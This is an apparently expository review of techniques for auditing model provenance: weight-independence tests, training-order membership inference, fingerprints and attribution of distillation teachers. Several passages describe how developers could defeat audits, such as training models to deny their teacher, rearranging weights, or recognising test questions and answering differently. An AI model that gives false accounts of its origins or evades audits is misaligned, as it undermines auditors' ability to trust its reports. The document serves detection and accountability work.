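An auditor could try to train an adapter that makes a model name its teacher, the model whose answers it was fine-tuned on. The auditor would fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model on answers from known teachers, train the adapter on those copies, and attach it to a suspect model that started from the same base. This requires the weights of both the suspect and the base, and enough computing power to train all the copies. Someone who can only use a chat website couldn't do it, and an adapter built for one base model won't generally work on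 another.

If this worked, the suspect might print "I was trained on Claude's outputs", but the sentence would not be testimony in any useful sense, because the auditor would have chosen the possible answers and taught the model when to give them. The adapter would be a measuring instrument that uses the suspect's own machinery. Its output would be evidence of a trace, to be judged by the adapter's error rates and not by the first-person wording. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same or fewer resources. By that standard, a teacher adapter would have to beat a classifier that looks at the suspect's answers, like the one that picked the right student 88 percent of the time in the tests by Li, Huang and colleagues.

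The same method can train false reports, because the formula doesn't require the answers *yᵢ* to be true. A developer could teach a model to say that it learned only from licensed books, much as identity training teaches it a name. The AuditBench models show that training can also suppress true reports. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter got a correct description at least once from 50 of the 56 models, so someone who has the weights can sometimes get past this kind of concealment. But those models had been trained to resist questions, not adapters. A developer who expected an auditor to use an adapter could train the model against it, and the auditor would then need evidence that the adapter still works.

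### Testing on models with known histories

Before anyone relies on a model's report about its teacher, whether or not the model uses an adapter, they should test the method on models whose training they controlled. A fair test needs several kinds of model, because each can expose a different error.

| Known history | Right answer | What a wrong answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on T's outputs, with all names removed | T | The method depends on the name being in the data |
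| Trained on another teacher's outputs | The other teacher | It confuses teachers, or favors famous ones |
| Trained on human-written answers | No teacher | It invents teachers |
| Trained on web text that includes some of T's outputs | No deliberate distillation | It can't tell distillation from contamination |
| Trained on T's outputs, then on much other data | T | It reports current behavior, not history |
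| Trained on T's outputs, then trained to deny it or to blame another company | T | A developer can defeat it |

The fourth row may be impossible to satisfy, because training on the same outputs from T could produce the same weights no matter how the developer obtained those outputs. In that case, the method could support only the weaker claim that the model learned from T's text.

The test models must also differ from those used to train the method in more than their labels. Shenoy and colleagues rewrote some of their training data to remove incidental clues that an adapter could exploit. Yoshida and colleagues kept all models from the same uploader on the same side of the split, so that an adapter couldn't succeed by recognizing one uploader's habits. A test of teacher identification would similarly need students made by other people, with different prompts and training settings. It should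 also include students of a teacher the method has never seen, for which the correct answer is that the teacher is unknown.

The number of models tested limits how low a false positive rate the test can establish. If a method produces no false positives on 59 independent innocent models, its true false positive rate is below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 models. Asking a few models many questions does not substitute for testing more models. If every test model descends from one base model, as the adapter method requires, the measured rate applies only to descendants of that base.

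## Testing whether one model's weights come from another's

An investigator would need 299 unrelated models to show by trial that a method's false positive rate is below 1 percent. Some tests of whether one model's weights come from another's don't need those trials. Developers make random choices when they train a model, and an investigator can calculate how often an unrelated model would seem to share those choices by chance. These tests also don't depend on anything the model says about itself.

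### Comparing two sets of weights

Before training begins, the developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) base a test on these starting values. Anyone with both models' weights can run it. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. This holds whenever the developers drew the starting values separately, even if they trained both models on the same data. It also holds for a student model that starts from its own random values and learns from a teacher's outputs, so the test isn't designed to detect that kind of distillation.

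The test works because parts of a model are interchangeable. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number and passes it on. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. The random starting values could just as easily have come out in the swapped order, and ordinary training treats all units alike. A shuffled copy of a finished model is therefore as likely a product of training as the model itself. To test whether models A and B are related, the investigator can:

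1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again, repeating this for 99 shuffled copies.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A is. If there are none, the p-value is 1/100.

If A and B are independent, the real A is no more likely to be closest to B than any shuffled copy, so it is the closest of the 100 only 1 percent of the time. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 5 in B still resembles unit 5 in A, and shuffling the units removes that resemblance.

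Getting a very small p-value this way would take a huge number of copies. A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B and checks whether the pairs are in the same order in both models. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the investigator can calculate the p-value directly and combine the results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. It gave tiny p-values for all 69 related pairs, some below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. The related pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, which are separated by 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third as much as Llama 2 itself received. The method also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

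A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would produce a value this low 1 percent of the time, not that there is a 1 percent chance that the models are unrelated. An auditor who uses 0.01 as the threshold therefore has a false positive rate of 1 percent. This rate is mathematically guaranteed if A had random starting values and ordinary training. The guarantee requires no assumptions about B, so A's owner can rely on a positive result without trusting B's developer. When the p-value is 10⁻³⁰⁷, the main risk is a mundane error, such as comparing the wrong files, rather than coincidence.

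If the test rejects independence, B may come from A, A may come from B, or both may come from a third model. The test can't tell these cases apart, but release dates and documents often can. Two developers could also have started from the same random values, for example by using the same code with the same default seed, the number from which software generates its random values. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that traces of the starting values survive training on about 10 billion tokens. It also found that training on the same data in the same order did not make models with different starting values match. A shared seed could therefore explain matching weights, but shared data alone is unlikely to.

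### Why cruder similarity scores mislead

Unrelated models can be closer to each other than related ones, so a simple threshold on closeness can't reliably show whether one model came from another. Zhu and colleagues found that the next-token probabilities of Code Llama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, an independent model with the same architecture. Earlier research had found the same problem with the plain distance between two models' weights.

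A model's architecture and training recipe affect how large its weights are, and so how far they are from any other model's. Comparing against shuffled copies removes this effect, because a shuffled copy has the same architecture and exactly the same numbers as the original. Zhu and colleagues compared the distance between two models with the distances for shuffled copies, and this comparison reliably separated related from unrelated models.

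They also trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting values and the order of the data. These models were about as alike as independent models can be. At four points in training, the faster test gave p-values from 0.12 to 0.82, so it produced no false positives.

The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, and it fails if someone rearranges B's units after copying A. A more robust version matches A's units to B's twice, using a different set of weights in each layer each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Rearranging the units changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but across the 141 unrelated pairs its values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues also took a model derived from Llama 2 and replaced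 a block in one of its 32 layers with a new one trained from scratch. The test still detected the link to Llama 2, whichever layer they changed.

The robust test can also compare models of different sizes, layer by layer. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means deleting some of its weights, and the test identified the layers that Meta had probably kept. A position-by-position comparison also showed that StripedHyena, which has an unusual hybrid design, shares some parts with Mistral 7B. Comparing weights can therefore reveal shared origins even after a model has been compressed or spliced into another, and can show which parts were reused.

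### The order of the training data

Someone who can only send queries to a suspect model can't compare its weights, but the order of the training data is random too. Developers usually shuffle their training text. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and a model fine-tuned from another inherits this pattern. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use it to test whether model B derives from model A. (A palimpsest is a manuscript on which traces of earlier writing show through.) The steps are:

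1. A's owner draws a random sample of passages from A's training data and notes when A saw each one.
2. The owner obtains the probability that B assigns to each passage.
3. The owner divides it by the probability from a reference model that doesn't derive from A, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. The owner ranks the passages by this ratio and by their place in the training order, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

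If *x* is a passage, *t* its place in the order, and *R* the reference model, the test statistic is

rank correlation of log [*P*_B(*x*) / *P*_R(*x*)] with *t*

If model B has no connection with model A's training run, any correlation is due to chance, because the shuffle was random. This holds even if B's developer used exactly the same data, since B would have seen it in a different order. The investigator can therefore calculate an exact p-value.

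The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With *n* passages, chance alone produces a correlation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.001 for a million passages. A correlation of 0.01 is ten times that, with a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, using 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. Some of the models had been merged in a simple way, by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but four of the 29 Pythia derivatives, and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo derivatives. The four exceptions were among the smallest models, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the Pythia models they came from. For six models trained on neither of the two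 Pythia orders, every p-value was above 0.1.

The test also exposed an evident error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. The model is supposed to have been trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that dataset. They correlated with the order of the original Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

These results depend on good reference models. For one Pythia model and 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with another model trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Few companies have published such a model, though some may have one internally.

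Further training weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily erase it. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the period that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, and they still got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ by querying 64 million tokens. Another had trained on 2.3 trillion more, and they needed to query 256 million tokens to get a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

Many APIs return text without probabilities. In that case, the owner can give the model the start of a passage and check whether it produces the passage's next token. Doing this once for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for OLMo 7B. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test using 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices, so cost is unlikely to prevent such a test.

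Sometimes the owner can't query the suspect and has only text that it may have written, such as an account's posts. One method looks in the text for phrases from A's training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens to show a consistent signal. Another repeats the last part of A's training several times with the data reshuffled, and checks whether the text is more likely under the original A than under the retrained copies. In very small models, this worked with 320 tokens, but not if the suspect's developer had fine-tuned it on even 1 percent as much data as A's pre-training used.

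The bigger obstacle is that the test needs A's training data in the order A saw it, and most developers keep that secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. An outside auditor would also need proof that the owner recorded the order before the dispute, because an owner who invented an order after seeing B's probabilities could produce any correlation they liked.

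### Comparing outputs with those of unrelated models

An investigator who doesn't have the training order can check whether two models give unusually similar answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its candidate parent the same random sentence openings and count how often they choose the same next token. They avoid openings like "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue the same way. They also compare the suspect with a set of control models, and report a link only if it agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control.

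The evaluation covered two collections containing more than 600 models in total. With 3,000 prompts per model, the method found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive verdicts were correct. For tests of a single parent named in advance, almost all positive verdicts were correct.

With more prompts, the method found more of the derived models, but a smaller share of its positive results were correct. A larger sample reduces the influence of luck, so the test starts to pick up small but real similarities between models that share no weights. The usual 5 percent significance level limits only the errors that come from the random choice of prompts, so the false positive rate for weight derivation can be higher than 5 percent.

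The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls drawn at random, 55 percent of the positive results were correct in the collection of general-purpose models and less than 10 percent in the more varied one. Two medical models, for instance, may often give the same answers because both are specialized in medicine, so testing one against the other requires other medical models as controls.

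Shared training data can have the same effect. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models trained separately, one on the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The models agreed on 79.8 percent of next tokens, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1 percent. Nikolić and colleagues' method, with its ten standard controls, gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ for the two independent models, which would have been strong but false evidence that one came from the other. A control trained on the Pile would probably have prevented this error, but investigators often don't know what data a suspect model was trained on.

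*TokenPrint* found that this similarity extends across companies and designs. It measured excess similarity between outputs and gave GPT-NeoX-20B, a separate project by Pythia's developer, a score of 0.43 with the Pythia models, the same score they had with one another. Cerebras-GPT, which another company trained on the Pile with a different tokenizer (the tool that divides text into tokens), scored 0.35. RWKV-4-Pile scored 0.43 although it has a fundamentally different architecture. High agreement between outputs can therefore be evidence that models share a dataset, which is a different claim from one model's weights coming from another's.

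### Choosing more distinctive questions

A fingerprint is a measurable property of a model that survives modification and identifies its source. Random prompts make a weak fingerprint, because most of a model's answers are ones that many models would give. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, instead look for multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong in an unusual way. (Krishna and Jain's study of false identity claims has the same name but is unrelated.)

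Zhang and colleagues start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public exam set, and keep those on which the source model picks the same wrong answer by a wide margin, whatever the order of the options. They then favor questions on which an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. The 40 best questions make up the fingerprint, and the suspect model's score is the share of its answers that match the source's. The method tests whether the suspect has inherited the source's decision regions, their term for the sets of questions to which a model gives a particular answer.

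Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, the assistant version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its base model 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the assistant version matched it 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times.

The main test covered 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones. At a threshold with a 1 percent false positive rate, the method detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs. A score above that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 88, which would raise a 20 percent probability of a link to 96 percent. But the threshold depends on only six or seven unrelated pairs, and the pairs are not independent because they come from 56 models, so the true false positive rate could be noticeably higher.

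In a second test, Zhang and colleagues deployed the suspect models in different ways, for example by adding system prompts, search results or instructions to reason first. The method detected 93.5 percent of related pairs, again at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Nikolić and colleagues' method detected only 19.4 percent in the main test, but that test exaggerates the gap between their method and Zhang and colleagues'. Half of the source models received plain text while many of the suspect models received questions in a chat format, and this mismatch hurts a method that compares exact tokens. When all the models received plain text, Zhang and colleagues' method detected 89.8 percent and the best competing method detected 81.6 percent.

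Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for strings of text that make the source model slightly more likely to output one randomly chosen word than another. Because these biases are slight, an unrelated model is unlikely to share the whole set. They tested five base models against 463 variants with further training and 230 compressed ones, and report high detection rates with almost no false positives. Most of the variants they missed had become much worse at standard benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, however, the same method detected only 7.1 percent of related pairs. An investigator should therefore measure a fingerprint's error rates under the conditions in which the suspect model runs.

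### Searching a pool of possible sources

The investigator often doesn't know which model to suspect. Running a test with a 1 percent false positive rate on 50 unrelated candidates gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that several existing methods became less accurate in this way as the pool of candidates grew.

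Their own method compares all the candidates together, testing whether the one closest to the suspect is closer than expected if all were equally distant. If so, it adds that candidate to a set of likely sources and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate is unusually close. This allows for several sources, as when a developer merges two models or fine-tunes a model that someone else had already fine-tuned.

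The method returns a set of candidate ancestors and guarantees that, with enough prompts, the set will include all the real ones at least 95 percent of the time. Tests of the method covered 455 models with up to 3 billion weights and used 100,000 prompts. When a pool of 50 candidates included two real ancestors, the set contained both 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

That guarantee covers only missed sources, so the method can still flag a model that didn't derive from any candidate. Unrelated candidates are never all equally distant from the model being tested, because some will share its data or purpose, and one of them can stand out without being a source. Such mistakes were rare when Qiu and colleagues used the method to flag models derived from any candidate in the pool, with at least 97 percent of flags correct.

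They also propose using the p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", where a high value supports a developer's denial of copying. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor in the candidate pool. But a model copied from a source outside the pool would also score high, so the score's reliability depends on which candidates the pool includes.

### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can also plant a fingerprint, for example by fine-tuning a model to complete a secret random string. If a suspect model completes the string when given its beginning, it probably derives from the fingerprinted model. False positives become less likely as the completion gets longer. An unrelated model has about a one in 4 billion chance of guessing 32 random binary digits, if the string hasn't leaked into its training data.

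The developer has to plant the signal before release, so the method can't help with models that are already public. Hu and colleagues add that changing a model to carry a signal can make it perform worse. Once the developer reveals the secret string to prove a case, anyone can block it or train the model not to complete it. Further training can also remove a planted signal by accident. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text a model writes.

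### Suspects that try to avoid detection

Most of these tests have been tried only on models whose developers weren't trying to defeat the tests. The last column of the table describes what could happen if developers did try.

| Test | What a positive result supports | False positives | If the suspect's developer adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison of weights | The two models' weights are not independent | The auditor sets the rate | Rearranging the weights defeats it |
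| Robust comparison of weights | The same, including for single layers | None evident in 141 unrelated pairs, but no guarantee | It withstood the changes that Zhu and colleagues tried |
| Training order | The suspect is not independent of the owner's training run | The auditor sets the rate, if the recorded order is genuine | Heavy further training can hide the link, at some cost in money or quality |
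| Next-token agreement | The suspect resembles the candidate more than any control | 5 to 10 percent of positive verdicts, and more with poor controls | Nikolić and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen |
| Unusual wrong answers | The suspect shares the source's distinctive choices | About 1 percent at the chosen threshold | Zhang and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen |
| Provenance set | These candidates are unusually close to the suspect | No guarantee; few in tests | It is as vulnerable as the similarity measure it uses |
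| Planted string | The suspect learned the secret | Negligible while the string is secret | Discovering the string is enough to defeat it |

An evader can change the weights without changing what the model does, train the model further until the traces fade, or have the host recognize test questions and answer them differently. The last method could undermine any test that relies on queries, especially if the questions come from a public set like MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing questions from several sources or writing private ones. An auditor with access to the weights doesn't have to rely on the host's answers, but must still check that the public uses a model with those weights.

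Evasion mostly causes tests to miss real links between models, so it weakens negative results much more than positive ones. If a developer knew which test was coming and had time to prepare, a negative result on next-token agreement is little evidence that the model is original.

A negative result also doesn't rule out distillation, since a comparison of weights should show no link between a teacher and a student that started from its own random values. Tests based on outputs are less clear-cut, because a student may pick up some of its teacher's choices. Zhang and colleagues count some distilled variants among their related models. The training-order test might also react to a student, since text written by a model carries faint traces of the order in which it was trained, but Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test any students. None of these methods has a measured detection rate for students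 with independent starting weights, so an investigator who suspects distillation needs a test built for it.

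## Testing whether a model was trained on another model's outputs

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up the teacher's writing habits, even when the two models' weights are unrelated. Tests for distillation look for those habits in the text the student writes or in the text it predicts unusually well. Stylometric attribution uses only the text a model writes, and infers from wording and syntax which model wrote it or which teacher that model learned from.

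### Recognizing the author

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each to identify which model wrote an answer. The classifier was right on 97.1 percent of new answers, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

To find out what carried the signal, they stripped or altered the answers and trained the classifier again on what remained.

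| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings, bold text and lists | 73.1% |
| Answers that another model had translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

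Much of the signal is in word choice. ChatGPT favors "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favors "based on" and "according to" and uses "the" and "and" less than the others. But the classifier still did well on a Chinese translation, which contains none of those English words, so the models must also differ in what they say and how much detail they give.

These conditions were favorable, because one of five known models had written each whole answer. Accuracy in telling apart four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was 59.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports about 60 percent accuracy for a classifier that had to identify whether GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or Claude had polished the abstract of an academic paper. Most of the content in such an abstract is the human author's. That classifier also fairly often mistook human writing for a model's.

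### Recognizing the author's teacher

A model fine-tuned on another model's outputs picks up some of that model's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell their outputs apart only 59.8 percent of the time, down from 96.5 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the outputs of those two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

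Identifying the teacher model whose outputs a student model was trained on is still harder than identifying which model wrote a text. A classifier that identifies authors is trained on texts by the same model it has to recognize, but one that identifies teachers is trained on the teacher's texts and then applied to the student's. The student's texts mix the teacher's patterns with patterns from the base model and the rest of the training data.

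Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training and then tested it on Grok's answers, it labeled 82.8 percent of them ChatGPT. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT, or ChatGPT may just have the most typical assistant style, since most of Claude's and Gemini's answers were also labeled ChatGPT when those models were left out. In the same experiment, the classifier attributed 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's own answers to Phi-4. Taking that as evidence that ChatGPT learned from Phi-4 would reverse the actual relationship, because Phi-4's developers at Microsoft used GPT's outputs to train it.

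In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 "student" models on tasks such as summarizing news, using answers from one of five open "teacher" models, and then tried to identify each student's teacher from its outputs. Two obvious methods failed. A student's texts were not reliably most similar to its own teacher's, and teachers did not reliably assign high probability to their own students' texts. Gemma, for example, assigned unusually low probability to some summaries written by one of its students.

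Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house" becomes determiner, adjective, noun. Using the 50 most common sequences of four tags, they trained a classifier on the teachers' texts and applied it to the students' texts. It identified the right teacher 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent for guessing. These accuracies are well above chance but too low to support an accusation. Wadhwa and colleagues call their practical implications "a bit unclear".

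### Comparing a student with its earlier self

An investigator can subtract most of what the student had before distillation, if an earlier version of the student is available. This is the idea behind *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, by Rawat, Chen and colleagues. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of public prompts, which need not be the prompts that the developer used.
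2. Collect each candidate teacher's answers to them.
3. Measure how well the suspect model *S* predicts each answer, and how well an earlier checkpoint *R* from the same line predicts it.
4. Score each candidate by the average improvement from *R* to *S*.

For one answer, the score is

*f* = −(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

where ℓ is a model's average loss per token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token. A lower loss is a better prediction, so *f* is positive if the suspect predicts the answer better than its earlier version did.

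Suppose, with invented numbers, that candidate A writes dense text, on which the earlier checkpoint's loss is 1.10 and the suspect's is 0.80. Candidate B writes plain text, on which the losses are 0.60 and 0.50. The loss fell by 0.30 on A's text and by 0.10 on B's, which points to A. The suspect's loss alone would point to B, because it is lower on B's text, but that text was already easier for the earlier checkpoint to predict.

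Rawat and colleagues tested this by distilling three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B) into four small models, using two sets of mathematical and reasoning prompts. They kept the 19 students that improved. With a fourth candidate teacher added as a decoy, the score identified the right teacher for all 19. The suspect's loss alone identified the right teacher for only 2, which is worse than guessing. Comparing the wording of answers worked for Llama's students but mostly failed for the others.

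The test also worked with programming prompts on students that had learned from mathematical prompts. For each of seven public models that DeepSeek or other groups had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the test picked R1 from ten candidates.

R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. When Rawat and colleagues hid that reasoning and used only R1's final answers, the test never identified R1. They consider this a serious limitation for closed models, which often show only a summary of their reasoning. It may be less severe for those models, because the students in this test had learned from R1's full reasoning, whereas a closed model's student could learn only from what the API returned, and an investigator can collect the same kind of text. Rawat and colleagues did train four students on the summaries and answers of OpenAI's o1, but they used those students to check a different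 signal.

A teacher is also harder to recognize if it answered under unusual instructions. When Llama had followed a special template for mathematical solutions, the test identified it as the teacher of two of four students. Showing the candidates a few of the student's own answers, so that they imitated the format, raised that to three. The result also depends on the reference model. For one instruction-tuned student of GPT-OSS-120B, the test worked with an instruction-tuned reference and failed completely with a base model.

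### From the best candidate to an accusation

Some candidate always scores highest, even if the suspect learned from none of them. Before accusing anyone, Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin, which is the best candidate's average score minus the runner-up's. In the invented example it is 0.20. They fit a threshold for the margin on models with known teachers, and then apply a significance test:

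- For each prompt, subtract the runner-up's score from the leader's.
- Test whether the average of these differences is above the threshold. Testing against zero would be too lenient, because with about 200 prompts even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.
- Multiply the p-value by the number of rival candidates, to allow for having picked the leader after seeing the scores.
- Repeat with another set of prompts, and name a teacher only if both sets give a corrected p-value below 0.05 for the same candidate.

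Under this rule, the test identified the right teacher for 13 of the 19 students. It was correct for all 12 students of GPT-OSS and Qwen, which write out their reasoning, but for only one of the seven students of Llama, which doesn't.

They then removed the true teacher from the pool, so the correct verdict was to name nobody. The test made no false accusations among the 19 students when they set its threshold using other students of the same teachers, but five when they used only students of other teachers. An investigator who suspects a new teacher and has no known students of that teacher would have to use the second kind of threshold. A positive verdict then has a likelihood ratio of about 13/5, or 2.6, for the claim that one of the candidates taught the model rather than some teacher outside the pool. It would raise the probability of that claim from 20 percent to 39 percent.

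For the students of GPT-OSS, the corrected p-values were below 10⁻²⁶. Values this small show that the leader's advantage would persist with more prompts of the same kind, but not that distillation caused it.

The test needs token probabilities from both the suspect model and an earlier checkpoint, which the developer may never have released. It also assumes that the suspect model had at most one teacher among the candidates and learned from it in the last stage of training. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their test would identify if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them.

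### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the test to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. The reference was its own preview version from November 2024, which is about the best reference an outsider could get. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two in January 2025, ranked first on both sets of prompts by a wide margin. This is decent evidence that QwQ-32B learned from text like R1's, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba queried R1, used someone else's dataset of R1's answers, or used another model that had learned from R1.

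For DeepSeek-R1, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a far smaller and older model, so the score reflects everything that changed between the two generations, possibly including distillation.

A second signal suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on o1's outputs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic symbols. Rawat and colleagues wrote each of o1's answers in two ways, once with those characters and once with plain codes in their place, and measured how much the codes raised the suspect's loss relative to the reference. The increase was 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's outputs and at most 0.037 for nine Llama and Gemma models with no expected connection to o1.

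That number is more than ten times the difference for any known student of o1. No model with a known history produced anything similar in these tests, so there is no known case to compare it with, and the old reference model could account for some of it. Rawat and colleagues describe the signal as a cue rather than standalone evidence. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, employs one of the paper's six authors and helped fund the work.

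For GPT-OSS, OpenAI had published no suitable earlier checkpoint to use as a reference, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The top candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview. Almost any modern reasoning model would predict long chains of reasoning far better than GPT-2 does, so this ranking may reflect little more than which candidates write long chains of reasoning. R1 might also have learned from OpenAI's o1, in which case GPT-OSS could resemble R1 because both resemble o1. Rawat and colleagues call the conclusion highly uncertain and treat all three cases as preliminary.

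### Attribution from text alone

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, designed a method for an investigator who has no token probabilities and no earlier checkpoint. Their method, SCOUT, returns to parts of speech:

1. The suspect and every candidate answer the same prompts, 200 in most of the experiments. SCOUT keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
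2. It replaces the words with their parts of speech, leaves punctuation and formatting marks in, and counts every sequence of three, four or five tags.
3. It averages the counts over all of a candidate's answers. This average is the candidate's profile.
4. It drops the 15 percent of sequences whose frequency varies least from one candidate to another, since they can't help to tell candidates apart.
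5. It measures the distance from each of the suspect's answers to each profile, and averages over the prompts.
6. It calibrates each distance against the distances between the candidates themselves.
7. It picks the candidate with the lowest calibrated score. If the runner-up is too close, it abstains.

The tag sequences correspond to habits a reader can spot. Llama-3.3-70B opens its steps with headings like "## Step 2", Qwen3-8B keeps writing "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third".

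Step 6 is what distinguishes SCOUT from a simple search for the most similar candidate. If *D*(*S*, *T*) is the average distance from suspect *S* to the profile of candidate *T*, then

*Z*(*S*, *T*) = [*D*(*S*, *T*) − average *D*(other candidates, *T*)] / σ(*T*)

where σ(*T*) is the standard deviation of the other candidates' distances to *T*, taken over individual answers. A strongly negative *Z* means that the suspect is much closer to *T* than the other candidates are.

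Here is one attribution with invented numbers and three candidates:

| Candidate | Suspect's distance | Other candidates' average distance | σ | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.09 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.3 |

The suspect model is closest to B, but so are the other models, because B's writing resembles that of most models. The suspect is farther from A, but that distance is much more unusual. A has the lowest score, 1.5 below B's, so SCOUT names A if the threshold is 1.0.

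Suppose the investigator had not thought to include A. B's only comparison is then C, at a distance of, say, 0.52, and C's only comparison is B, at 0.62. With the same values of σ, the scores become −0.75 for B and −0.2 for C. B's lead of 0.55 is below the threshold, so SCOUT abstains, whereas a method that had to choose would have chosen B.

### Students that kept training

Developers rarely release a model straight after distillation. Jang and colleagues therefore collected 12 public models that descend from two students of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Various groups had trained these models further, ten of the 12 by reinforcement learning or self-play without any new R1 answers. The table shows how many of the 12 each method attributed to R1 when choosing among ten candidates.

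| Method | Math (OpenMathInstruct) | Math (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Likelihood test, with the checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Likelihood test, with an already distilled checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as a judge of style | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
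| Solar Pro 4 as a judge of style | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

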